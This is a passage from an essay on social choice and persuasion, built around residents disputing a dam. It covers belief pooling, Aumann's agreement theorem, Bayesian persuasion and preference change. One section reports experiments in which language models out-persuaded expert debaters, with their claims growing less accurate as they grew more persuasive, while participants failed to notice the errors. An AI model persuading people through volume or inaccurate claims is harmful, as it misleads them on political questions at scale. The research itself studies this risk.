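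In 2020 Mongin and Pivato named this problem complementary ignorance. It also affects the restricted Pareto principle of Gilboa and colleagues, which applies only where everyone agrees on the probabilities. Pivato and Tchouante give an abstract example in the published version of *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2024), and a similar one can be set in the valley. Suppose the dam is going ahead, and the fish will survive only if the water stays at its present temperature. Everyone starts out believing that the water will get warmer with probability 3/7, get colder with probability 3/7 and stay the same with probability 1/7. Then, in private, Ada learns that it won't get colder and Ben learns that it won't get warmer.

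| | Warmer | Same | Colder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Linear pool | 3/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Geometric pool | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both now think there is a 3/4 chance the fish will die, and both want to pay for a hatchery to replace them. They have the same tastes and agree on the probability, so the restricted principle requires the group to want the hatchery too. Yet their combined information shows that the temperature will stay the same and the hatchery would waste money. Pivato and Tchouante add that a planner who knew people's beliefs well enough to apply the restricted principle would already know enough to combine their information.

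Geometric pooling gets this right because it rules out any possibility that someone gives a probability of zero. It would also get the urn right if the observer pooled beliefs about the four possible pairs of draws, since white and white is the only pair that both people think possible. In general, if people start with the same probabilities, private information rules out some states for each of them and leaves the relative chances of the rest unchanged, so pooling state by state gives the beliefs they would have if they shared everything. But everyone has to report a probability for every state, including states that describe what the others have seen. Baccelli and Stewart, in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, say that geometric pooling matches full Bayesian reasoning about other people's beliefs only under restrictive conditions.

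With less detailed reports, the right answer depends on where the numbers came from. Suppose Ada and Cara both start at 0.5, and each reads a survey that favours the fish dying by 4 to 1. Both now say 0.8. If they read the same survey, the group should say 0.8 too. If they read two independent surveys, the combined odds are 16 to 1 and the group should say 0.94. Geometric pooling gives 0.8 if each weight is one half, and 0.94 if each weight is one. According to a Paris School of Economics summary of Dietrich's work, some versions of group Bayesianism require the weights to add up to one, while others require only that they not be zero. Both cases produce the same two reports of 0.8, so no pooling rule can give the right answer in both, and the residents would do better to ask Ada and Cara what they read.

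### Separating facts from values

Pivato and Tchouante regard the choice of group beliefs as an epistemic question, about what is likely to be true, and the choice of group utility as an ethical one. Different pooling rules suit different circumstances, and the reasons for choosing one needn't favour any particular way of weighing people's interests. For example, whether Ada and Cara read the same survey has no bearing on how much Ada's electricity should count against Cara's river. Pivato and Tchouante therefore object to theorems that settle both questions at once, such as those of Dietrich and of Gilboa and colleagues, and they prove two separate theorems instead.

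The first concerns utility. To separate it from beliefs, Pivato and Tchouante need events whose probabilities everyone agrees on. They use an idea that the mathematician Henri Poincaré applied to roulette wheels. Ada and Cara may disagree completely about how many metres of rain will fall next year, but both will put the chance that the fifth decimal digit of that number is a 7 at very nearly one in ten. Their probabilities get closer for later digits. Machina later called this almost-objective uncertainty.

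Pivato and Tchouante apply a Pareto principle only to options that depend on such events. If everyone prefers one option to another as the digits get increasingly remote, the group must not have the opposite preference. Under some technical assumptions, they prove that a group obeys this principle exactly when its utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, plus a constant. This is Harsanyi's conclusion, though some weights may be zero. The principle doesn't constrain the group's beliefs, because everyone assigns practically the same probabilities to remote digits, so preferences about them don't reflect anyone's beliefs about the rain. It also avoids complementary ignorance, because if Ada learns that next year will be wet, she learns almost nothing about the fifth digit.

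The second theorem concerns beliefs and avoids disagreements in taste by covering only options with two possible outcomes that everyone ranks the same way, such as winning a prize or not. If all the members prefer one such option to another, they must all think it more likely to deliver the better outcome, and the theorem's principle is that the group must then prefer it too. When everyone has precise probabilities, a group obeys this principle exactly when its probabilities are a weighted average of its members'. The theorem doesn't restrict the group's utility function, except that it must rank the two outcomes as everyone does.

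This brings back linear pooling and its problems. Suppose the two people at the urn are offered a shared prize for guessing whether the number of white balls is even or odd. If both drew white, both want to bet on odd, and the principle makes the group place a bet that it is certain to lose. Pivato and Tchouante themselves object to averaging on these grounds. Because there are two theorems, a group can accept the first and reject the second, adding up utilities as Harsanyi did and settling its beliefs from the evidence.

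People may still mix the two questions in practice. If a group takes its probabilities from people with a stake in the outcome, they can influence the decision through the beliefs they report as well as through their preferences. When the residents' probabilities were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.35, the average led the valley to build the dam. If Cara, who opposes the dam, claimed to believe 0.8 instead of 0.35, the average would rise to 0.5 and stop it. Under geometric pooling, if she claimed to be certain that the fish will die, the group would have to be certain too, unless someone else claimed to be certain of the opposite.

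### When people hold a range of probabilities

Pivato and Tchouante distinguish a third question from the other two and leave it for later work: how cautious the group should be when its members aren't sure which probabilities are right. *Aggregating Tastes, Beliefs, and Attitudes under Uncertainty* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2014), a working paper that preceded their 2016 article, shows how caution can create agreement that doesn't mean much.

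In their example, a country is considering a device to protect its fish from predators that would arrive if the sea warmed by three degrees or more. With less warming, the device would reduce the catch. The technology and fishing industries both consider anything from two to four degrees of warming possible, and both want the device. The technology industry wants it because it would be paid to build it. The fishing industry judges each option by its worst case, and wants the device only as insurance. If a neighbouring country agreed to let the fishing industry use safer waters after severe warming, the industry would no longer want the device.

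Danan and colleagues therefore count only the preferences that hold under every probability a person finds plausible. That approach, described earlier, breaks down when no probability is plausible to everyone, so they also consider a weaker principle, which applies only when everyone agrees on how much the possible outcomes are worth. The group's range can then be any part of the span from the lowest probability that anyone finds plausible to the highest. (With more than two states, it can contain any weighted averages of the members' probabilities.)

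Kurata and Nakamura think this gives the group too much freedom. In a second example, their politicians Ann and Bob have the same interests but different beliefs. A reform is worth 30 to both of them in one state and −70 in the other, and the status quo is worth 0, so the reform is better only if the probability of the first state is above 0.7. Ann finds anything from 0.6 to 0.8 plausible, so she can't say which is better. Bob's range is 0.2 to 0.3, so he is against the reform.

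Neither Ann nor Bob thinks the reform is at least as good as the status quo. Yet Danan and colleagues' weaker principle allows the group to adopt 0.8 as its only probability, which makes the reform worth 10. Kurata and Nakamura want the group to respect this kind of agreement too, provided people have the same tastes about the outcomes in question. They prove that, for any choice of one plausible probability from each person, the group's range must then also contain some weighted average of those probabilities. If the choice is 0.6 from Ann and 0.3 from Bob, the range must include a number from 0.3 to 0.6. The reform is worth between −40 and −10 at any such number, so the group can no longer endorse it.

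It follows that the group can't discard a probability that everyone finds plausible. Suppose Ada's range for the fish dying is 0.5 to 0.8, Ben's is 0.3 to 0.6 and Cara's is 0.5 to 0.7. Under the two principles, the group's range must include 0.5 to 0.6, and it may extend as low as 0.3 and as high as 0.8. If the residents use the narrow range, the dam's total value is between −2.5 and −4.4, and they turn it down. If they use the wide one, the value is between 1.3 and −8.2, and they can't rank building the dam against not building it. The principles permit either range. The wide one reflects everyone's doubts, but residents who use it and have to decide will need a further rule, such as going by the worst case, and that would again raise the question of how cautious to be.

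People can also be unsure of their tastes. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, study people who know the probabilities but have several plausible utility functions. The same principle about withheld judgements leads to a matching result. For every way of choosing one utility function from each person, the group must have a utility function that is a weighted sum of those chosen. They don't need to restrict the principle to cases where people have the same tastes, and assume only that there is some pair of outcomes that everyone ranks the same way under all their utility functions.

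Suppose the residents all put the chance of the fish dying at 0.4, but Ben can't decide whether the dam with dead fish is worth −6 or −2 to him. With equal weights, the dam's total value is −0.6 on the first figure and 1 on the second. If the residents keep those weights, they have to keep both totals, and can't say whether the dam is better than no dam. More evidence about the fish might move the probability far enough down or up to give both totals the same sign. But at 0.4, the residents can't rank the two options until Ben works out how much he cares about the fish.

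## Resolving conflict by changing what people believe

Belief pooling gives the valley a single probability that the fish will die, but it doesn't change what the residents believe. Someone who wants to end the dispute could try to change their beliefs instead. Suppose Ben opposes the dam because he puts the chance of the fish dying at 0.5. He would support it if his estimate were below 0.4, so Ada wants to bring it below that level.

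She could share evidence by giving Ben every survey she has. She could select evidence by showing him only the surveys that favour the dam, or by commissioning only studies that probably will. She could persuade him by means that have no bearing on whether the fish will survive, such as repeating her claim until it sounds familiar or making it over a good dinner. Or she could deceive him, for example with a forged survey. There is no sharp line between these methods. If Ada has ten surveys and nine predict that the fish will die, showing Ben only the tenth, although everything in it is true, misleads him about as well as a forgery would.

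### What true information does to a conflict

Even full and honest sharing of information doesn't always lead people to agree. It would have stopped the duel, because if both men had learned that they were evenly matched, each would have valued fighting at 0.5 − 2.5 = −2 and called it off. But it could have turned the agreement over the bridge into a dispute. If the people of L had learned that T's businesses were certain to move in, the bridge would have been worth 2 to the modernisers and −5 to the traditionalists. And Ada and Cara would disagree whatever they learned about the fish, because their tastes put them on opposite sides either way.

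So agreement is a poor guide to whether people are right. At least one group in L is badly wrong about T's businesses, yet everyone there wants the bridge. Ada and Cara could know everything about the fish and still disagree. Someone who mainly wants agreement will sometimes have a reason to keep people misinformed. If the organisation paying for the bridge only wanted L's consent, it would be better off not looking into T's plans.

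### Agreeing to disagree

There is some reason to expect honest people to converge on questions of fact. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) considered two people with the same prior, meaning the probabilities they held before either learned anything privately. He proved that if their posteriors for some event, the probabilities they hold afterwards, are common knowledge, then those posteriors must be equal. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

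In his example, two people start out thinking every possible bias of a coin equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. The one who gets heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the one who gets tails puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

Reaching agreement can take several rounds. In another example adapted from Aumann, there are four equally likely states of the world, and the fish die in the first and the fourth. Ada knows only whether the true state is among the first two or the last two, and Ben knows only whether it is the fourth. The true state is the first, so Ada puts the chance of the fish dying at 1/2 and Ben puts it at 1/3.

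Ada and Ben can each work out the other's figure, but they still disagree, which is possible because the figures aren't common knowledge. As far as Ben knows, the state might be the third, and then Ada would have to allow for the fourth, in which Ben's figure would be 1. If Ben announces his 1/3, he publicly rules out the fourth state. Ada stays at 1/2. She would have dropped to 0 in the third state, so Ben can tell from her unchanged figure that the state is the first or the second, and he moves to 1/2 as well.

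The proof starts from Ada and Ben's common knowledge, which leaves open several possibilities about what Ada has learned privately. Her probability for the event is common knowledge, so it is the same under each possibility. The probability of the event given only the common knowledge is the average of her probability over these possibilities, so the two are equal. The same reasoning applies to Ben, and because they share a prior, his probability equals hers.

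The probability they agree on may be a poor estimate. In the earlier example, two people each drew a ball from an urn in private. If half the balls in the urn are white, each person would put the chance that they drew an even number of white balls between them at 0.5, whatever colour their own ball was. They could repeat this figure to each other forever and satisfy the theorem, but they would know the answer at once if they told each other which colours they had drawn. People who want to learn from one another should exchange reasons as well as probabilities.

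The theorem also assumes that both people update by Bayes' rule and only on things that are true, that this is common knowledge, and that they share a prior. Harsanyi defended the shared prior, arguing that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann was less sure. He noticed that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree heartily, though he didn't think this refuted Harsanyi, since they may suspect each other of the systematic biases that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had documented. He also thought that reconciling probabilities makes sense as a way of exchanging information, but not if people just have different priors. If that is how Ada and Ben differ, their disagreement alone gives neither of them a reason to change their probabilities.

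### Averaging with the neighbours

Few people reason like this about their neighbours' opinions. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described a simpler process, in which people repeatedly replace their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs of those they listen to, including themselves. Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, write it as

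p(*t*) = T p(*t* − 1)

where p(*t*) lists everyone's beliefs after *t* rounds, and each row of the table T shows how much weight one person gives to each of the others. Suppose the residents start at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and use these weights:

| | Weight on Ada | Weight on Ben | Weight on Cara | Starting belief | After one round | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
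| Ben | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Cara | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.35 |

They all end up at 0.35, although the plain average of their starting beliefs is 0.5. Ben now supports the dam, and its total value is slightly positive. Ada's starting belief counts for two thirds of the consensus, and Ben's and Cara's count for a sixth each. Ada has this much influence because she hardly listens to anybody, and she would have just as much if she knew nothing about fish. If Ada and Cara swapped listening habits, the residents would settle on 0.65.

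A consensus forms if everyone's opinion can reach everyone else, directly or through others, and a technical condition rules out endless cycles, such as two people swapping opinions every round. These conditions don't guarantee that the consensus is accurate, and its accuracy is unrelated to how quickly people reach it. Golub and Jackson study large societies in which each person's initial opinion is the truth plus an independent random error that is zero on average. As such a society grows, its consensus approaches the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero. If everyone listens to one person, they all inherit that person's error. A small group can also distort the consensus if everyone gives it some attention, even indirectly.

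DeGroot's rule also makes people count the same information more than once. Cara hears Ada's opinion through Ben, round after round, and treats it as new each time. Golub and Jackson cite experiments by Choi, Gale and Kariv on three-person networks. People in these experiments did better than DeGroot's rule in some circumstances, but still had trouble with repeated observations and with second-hand information of uncertain origin.

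### Choosing what Ben will learn

Ada can also win Ben over when he reasons perfectly and nobody tells him anything false. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, illustrate this with a prosecutor and a judge. Both think a defendant has a 30% chance of being guilty, and the judge convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. With no investigation, she would acquit everyone. The prosecutor chooses an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. The judge knows this, but an incriminated defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent, so she convicts all of them, which is 60% of defendants.

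Suppose Ben now puts the chance of the fish dying at 0.8, and supports the dam if the chance is 0.4 or lower. Ada pays for a study that never raises a false alarm but misses one disaster in six, perhaps because it is too short to detect slow deaths. By Ben's own probabilities, the possible results are:

| | Study finds no harm | Study finds harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish would survive | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
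| Fish would die | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Total | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |

If the study finds no harm, the chance that the fish will die is 0.13/0.33, or about 0.4, which is just low enough for Ben. So Ada persuades Ben a third of the time, though the fish would survive only a fifth of the time. The researchers truthfully report that they found no harm, and Ben knows how often such a study misses harm.

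Ada can't do better than this. The fish must survive in at least 60% of the cases where Ben supports the dam, and they survive in only 20% of all cases, so he can support it in at most 0.2/0.6, or one third, of all cases. Her study reaches this limit because it reports "no harm" in every case where the fish survive and in as many of the other cases as Ben will tolerate.

He gains nothing from the study, because after a finding of no harm, the dam is worth no more to him than having no dam. If the study never missed harm, he would get the dam only when the fish survive, which would be worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 to him on average. The fault is in the study's design, so checking each statement for accuracy would not reveal it.

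This result depends on Ada reporting the study honestly. Kamenica and Gentzkow contrast their model with others in which persuaders can say anything they like, or must tell the truth but can leave things out. They think honest reporting is a reasonable assumption where the law requires it, as when American prosecutors have to disclose evidence that favours the accused, or where researchers must register a drug trial in advance. They prove that a persuader can't gain more in any of the other models, but in those models the audience understands the persuader's strategy. Suppose instead that Ada secretly commissions five such studies, each of which misses harm independently of the others, and shows Ben only one that found no harm, if there is one. If the fish would die, at least one study will miss the harm about 60% of the time. Ben then supports the dam about 68% of the time, believing that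 the risk to the fish is 0.4 when it is really about 0.7.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that both sides start with the same beliefs. Alonso and Câmara drop this assumption in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*. If Ada starts at 0.2, she expects her slanted study to persuade Ben about 83% of the time, and a fully accurate study to persuade him 80% of the time. Someone who believes in her case may therefore gain little from slanting the evidence.

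With several voters, a persuader can exploit even complete and accurate information. Suppose the dam will flood the land of one of three residents, and each thinks it equally likely to be theirs. The dam is worth 1 to anyone it spares and −4 to the person it floods, so each resident expects it to be worth 2/3 − 4/3 = −2/3, and all three vote against it. If the builder publishes an accurate map showing whose land will flood, the other two vote for the dam, and it goes ahead whatever the map shows. Had the residents known the builder would do this, all three would have preferred no map. Alonso and Câmara (2016) prove in *Persuading Voters* that a politician can design public information so that different results win over different coalitions under any rule short of unanimity. Under simple majority rule, this can leave most voters worse off. They also give conditions under which a majority would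 prefer a supermajority or unanimity rule, and unanimity would have stopped this dam.

### Objections to engineered agreement

Suppose Ada brings both of her neighbours down to her own figure of 0.2, so they build the dam. If Cara's original figure of 0.8 was right, building it is a bad mistake, even if Ada was sincere. Before Ada changed their minds, the residents' beliefs averaged 0.5, which would have been high enough to stop the dam.

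Persuasion can also make people's opinions less useful as evidence. Suppose eleven people each have a 70% chance of judging correctly whether the fish will survive. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 92% of the time. If ten of them adopt the eleventh person's view, the group will be unanimous and right only 70% of the time. An outsider who didn't know how they came to agree would probably find the unanimous view more convincing than a split vote.

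In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues found in an experiment with 144 people that even mild social influence could do harm on simple tasks. They reported that it made people's estimates less diverse without reducing the group's error, and made people more confident without making them more accurate. The result is disputed. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) calls it surprising, because earlier work by Rowe, Wright and McColl had found that people did better when they saw statistics or arguments from the rest of their group. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reproduces the original result in a model, and concludes that whether influence helps depends on how diverse and how accurate the group was to begin with. That seems the most sensible reading, since keeping people's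 estimates independent does little to make a group accurate if its members all start out wrong in the same direction.

Shared errors are also harder to notice. While Cara expected the fish to die, she had a reason to go to the river and count them. Once she agrees with Ada, probably nobody will count them.

These objections don't give Ada a reason to keep a good survey to herself. Ben may be wrong too, and her silence wouldn't correct him. The risk that she is wrong matters less if her method works better for truths than for falsehoods. If the fish would die and she shows Ben all her evidence, it will tend to support that conclusion, and she will fail to persuade him. A good dinner would work equally well whether or not the fish would die. The risk that the persuader is wrong therefore counts much more heavily against charm, forgery and selective evidence than against sharing what one knows.

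Sharing evidence does make people's opinions less independent, but it also makes them better informed. The two people with the coin end up with the same figure, which is better than either of their original ones. An outsider can no longer learn much by counting how many people agree, but can ask them what they saw.

The case for persuasion is strongest when it corrects a plain falsehood. Suppose a forged map shows the dam flooding the school, and half the valley believes it. Whoever exposes the forgery is very unlikely to be wrong, and can show people how to check for themselves. The believers' opinions weren't independent in the first place, since they all came from one map. The correction might even increase conflict, if some people had sided with Cara only because of the school, but that is no reason to let them go on believing in the map. But few disputed claims are like this one. Whether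 the fish will survive is a forecast, and the argument for exposing a forgery doesn't apply to Ada's forecast just because she calls it a fact.

### Experiments on persuasion by AI

AI systems can talk people out of conspiracy theories or into them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found each effect. Experiments on political questions have measured how much people change their views and what causes the change.

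*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies. Almost 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale, before and after a text conversation with one of 19 language models. The models had instructions to argue for a position on one of 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive model at its ordinary settings, a version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by about 12 points. In separate comparisons, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

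Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average, despite widespread fears. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points. The most effective instruction was to use facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Telling stories or appealing to moral values worked less well.

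The models' claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. Overall, 81% of the claims checked were accurate. But when a later version of GPT-4o was told to use information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a system combining all the most persuasive features would have an effect of about 16 points, with nearly 30% of its claims inaccurate. Telling one model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of models continuing to make claims after they run out of accurate ones.

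The 2026 experiments compared AI with people who are good at persuading. They covered almost 19,000 conversations, and the participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The human persuaders included championship debaters, whom the researchers paid to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. On ten British policy questions, the effects in points were:

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
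|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limits also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the human and AI conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

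Participants were also bad at spotting errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up, and participants felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. This makes the epistemic objections more serious. Unlike a human debater, a single model can give the same wrong figure to millions of people, who may then take each other's agreement as confirmation.

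Most of the effect fades. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of it remained after a month. In September 2026, researchers recontacted participants from the later experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Repeated conversations might keep the effect going, but these experiments didn't test that. The participants were also paid volunteers, and other people may not spend 15 minutes arguing about policy with a chatbot.

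The effects extend beyond survey answers to behaviour. When participants could give some of a £1 bonus to a charity, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence, although neither effect was detectable four and a half months later. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizable effects on political behaviour.

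Warning people about AI persuasion may help protect them from it. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which some participants read a general warning before talking to a model that would try to change their minds. In one experiment, a further group also learned about that model's specific motives. As the title indicates, the warnings gave some protection. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, merely labelling a message as AI-generated has not been found to make it less persuasive.

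We can't tell from the participants' policy ratings alone how much of the change was in their beliefs and how much in their tastes, even though most of the persuasion came from facts.

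## Resolving conflict by changing what people want

Cara opposes the dam even if all the fish survive, so ending her conflict with Ada requires changing somebody's tastes. Suppose a drug could make Cara value the dam at 1 whether or not the fish die. If she took it, everyone in the valley would want the dam and would get what they wanted.

This possibility is awkward for preference utilitarianism, the theory that an action is right if it satisfies people's preferences as much as possible. In 2007 somebody using the name DanielLC asked on a utilitarian forum whether, if the aim is to make people's preferences and the universe coincide, it wouldn't be much easier to change the preferences. Wei Dai's *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem*, a later forum post, takes up the question. The argument behind it runs as follows:

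1. What matters is that people's preferences are satisfied.
2. A preference is satisfied when the world is the way the person prefers it to be.
3. A match of this kind can come about by changing the world or by changing the preference.
4. So changing a preference is as good as changing the world, if the match at the end is equally good.

### Satisfaction as a match

Zinke's definition of satisfaction in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* is the same as the argument's. Cara's preference that the river run free is satisfied if and only if the river runs free. She needn't know that it does or feel anything about it.

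Under this definition, deceiving people does not satisfy their preferences. In her simulated valley, Cara felt content because she believed the river ran free, but her preference was unsatisfied because the real river was dammed. The drug removes the preference itself, so no mismatch with the world remains. The argument therefore supports changing what people want from the world, but not deceiving them about it.

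The drug could make the match from Cara's side in two ways. It could remove her objection, which would raise the dam's value to her from −4 to 0 (with the chance of the fish dying at 0.2), or it could also make her like the dam, which would raise it to 1. The philosopher Christoph Fehige holds that only the first kind of change does a person any good, because an unsatisfied want is bad and satisfying it only removes that badness. His view has the bleak consequence that a life with every wish fulfilled is no better than never having been born. It also gives no reason, on Cara's behalf, to protect the river once she has stopped caring about it, because she then has no unsatisfied want about it.

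So the argument depends mostly on its first step, the claim that satisfaction is what matters. When Cara wants a free river, is the river itself valuable, or is it the match between the river and her wish?

### The river or the match

In *Value Based on Preferences* (Rabinowicz and Österberg 1996), Jan Österberg defends the satisfaction view, that the match between what a person wants and what happens has value. Wlodek Rabinowicz defends the object view, that the thing the person wants has value. If the valley builds the dam and gives Cara the drug, then on the satisfaction view her complaint is gone. On the object view, the free river had value, and removing her wish for it doesn't bring it back. In a shorter article in Swedish, Rabinowicz (1996) describes the joint paper as an attempt to clarify the disagreement, not to resolve it.

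The two philosophers trace their views to different ways of caring about other people, an idea that McNaughton and Garrard (1996) explain and criticise in a review. A participant identifies with Cara and takes over her preferences. From her position the river looks attractive, so this leads fairly naturally to the object view. A spectator stands back and wishes Cara well without wanting what she wants, which is supposed to lead to the satisfaction view. McNaughton and Garrard doubt that it does. Standing back doesn't reveal what makes a life go well, and it would be odd for a spectator who cares nothing about rivers or dams to care whether people get them. They think the satisfaction view has a better basis in welfarism, the view that value depends on how well people and animals fare. If faring well means having one's preferences satisfied, then value depends on the match between preferences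 and the world.

The object view fits ordinary motives better. Van Weelden (2018) points out in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value* that someone who goes to a party to dance is attracted by the dancing. Few people are attracted by the more complicated fact that they want to dance and are dancing. Van Weelden adds that on the satisfaction view, a match between desire and the world is good for people whether or not they want such matches. This is a strange implication if the theory's appeal was that people's own desires determine what is good for them.

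But the object view also has a serious difficulty. Rabinowicz accepts that if we now want the rain forests to survive even in a situation where nobody cared about them, their survival in that situation would have value, though it would satisfy no one. Van Roojen (1996) objects that this can lead to decidedly anti-utilitarian choices. For example, the inhabitants of an imaginary valley might all dislike wild rivers and want a dam. If actual people's love of wild rivers determines what is valuable there too, the object view could recommend leaving the valley's river alone. McNaughton and Garrard conclude that the object view isn't a form of utilitarianism, because it implies that a world can have value even if it contains no preferences to satisfy.

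van Roojen describes a version that avoids this. The things people want in each situation are what is good for them in that situation, so in the imaginary valley the good thing is a dam. This version is more humane, but it no longer counts against giving Cara the drug, because for a Cara who has taken it the dam is one of the good things. Van Weelden likewise notes that the object and satisfaction views can agree completely about how well off each person is. What made Rabinowicz's version resist the drug was that it held people's actual preferences fixed. The distinction between river and match therefore doesn't settle whether the residents may change Cara. They also have to decide which of her preferences, the old or the new, determine what is good.

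It also matters what kind of want is being changed. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, observes that people want some things only on the condition that they keep wanting them. Many people, for example, want to be married only if they would still want it once they were. Personal ideals are different, because someone who wants to be honest usually wants to be honest even in a future where they have stopped caring about honesty. Three of the 4 units that Cara loses from the dam come from living beside it, and she probably wouldn't mind living beside a dam she had stopped disliking. The other unit comes from the loss of the river itself. If she thinks the river should run free whether or not she cares about it, she would see losing that conviction as a second loss.

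### The preference adjustment machine

The satisfaction view has trouble with cases in which somebody creates desires in order to satisfy them. Derek Parfit imagined an offer to inject you with an addictive drug. Every morning you would wake with a very strong desire for another injection, and you would always have enough of the drug to satisfy it at once. Neither the drug nor the desire would feel pleasant or painful in itself. If a life is better when it has a greater sum of satisfied desires, accepting the offer would improve your life. You would rather not accept and would always regret it, but the morning desires would be stronger than the regret. Parfit expected few people to welcome the offer.

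Zinke extends the problem to everyone. Her preference adjustment machine deletes every unsatisfied preference and creates the strongest possible preference for whatever happens to be the case. For example, if the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, the machine's users want it to have died on a Tuesday. Once everyone is connected, they all want the world to be exactly as it is, so all their preferences are satisfied. No aggregation rule could satisfy preferences as well, and nobody would have had to build or protect anything. Zinke finds it counterintuitive that we should all be obliged to connect ourselves and each other. She tells readers who don't mind this consequence that the rest of her paper will not interest them.

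Zinke argues that counting people's preferences about their own preferences would not stop the machine, because it could remove those preferences first. Cara wants the river left alone, and presumably she also wants nobody to tamper with that wish. If the machine first removes her wish against tampering, she won't mind when it changes what she thinks of the river. The only wish that would resist this is one that refers to itself, such as a wish that nobody interfere with this very wish. Removing that wish would frustrate it, but the machine could outweigh the frustration with other satisfactions.

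This reply works as a defense of the satisfaction view, but it also shows how little the view protects anyone. On this view, Cara's refusal is one more unsatisfied preference, which the machine can delete along with the rest. If her refusal limits what others may do to her mind, the reason must be something other than the amount of satisfaction.

### When changing a preference seems right

Zinke doesn't conclude that changing preferences is always wrong. In one of her examples, a teenage daughter longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice. Singing lessons won't help, so she can have a satisfied preference only by acquiring a different one. Her parents might encourage an interest in painting or sports, or introduce her to punk music. In Zinke's other example, a couple is planning their honeymoon. One wants the sea and the other wants the mountains, they can't afford both, and they are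 determined to go together. If they ask a friend for advice, the friend can help only by bringing their preferences closer together.

Most people would approve of the parents and the friend. To distinguish such cases from the machine, Zinke therefore considers the principle that we should satisfy the preferences people actually have, and change them only if satisfying them is impossible, for instance because they are unrealistic or contradict each other. She doubts that a preference utilitarian can justify this principle. If only the amount of satisfaction counts, there is no reason to put existing preferences first. Giving them priority seems to rest on people's autonomy or on their having formed their preferences themselves.

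A more practical fault is that the principle would allow someone to change preferences in any disagreement over a shared outcome, and it doesn't indicate whose to change. The valley can't both have a dam and not have one, so the residents' preferences contradict each other just as the couple's do. Zinke mentions a person who wants to torture a cat. Everyone knows that the person's preference should change, but because it is cruel, not because it conflicts with the cat's. The conflict would be resolved equally well if the cat enjoyed being tortured.

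The honeymoon also differs from the dam because the couple asked for help. Each wants to be with the other more than either wants the sea or the mountains, so giving way serves something they both already care about. Cara hasn't asked for help and has no stronger wish that the dam would satisfy. The methods matter too, since the parents only show their daughter other things she might enjoy and leave her free to go on singing. (The next section considers what makes such a change acceptable.) These cases show that it can be good for people's tastes to change, but not that Ada is generally permitted to try to change Cara's.

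### Why unanimity stops guiding the choice

With a 0.2 chance of the fish dying, the dam is worth 5.2 to Ada, 2 to Ben and −4 to Cara. If Cara takes the drug that makes the dam worth 1 to her, all three support it. But another drug could instead make the dam worth −1 to Ada and Ben whatever happened to the fish, and then all three would oppose it. The table shows how much each resident prefers the valley's decision to the alternative, judged by their original tastes and by their final ones.

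| Decision | Ada, original | Ben, original | Cara, original | Ada, final | Ben, final | Cara, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the dam, change nobody | 5.2 | 2 | −4 | 5.2 | 2 | −4 |
| Build the dam, change Cara | 5.2 | 2 | −4 | 5.2 | 2 | 1 |
| No dam, change nobody | −5.2 | −2 | 4 | −5.2 | −2 | 4 |
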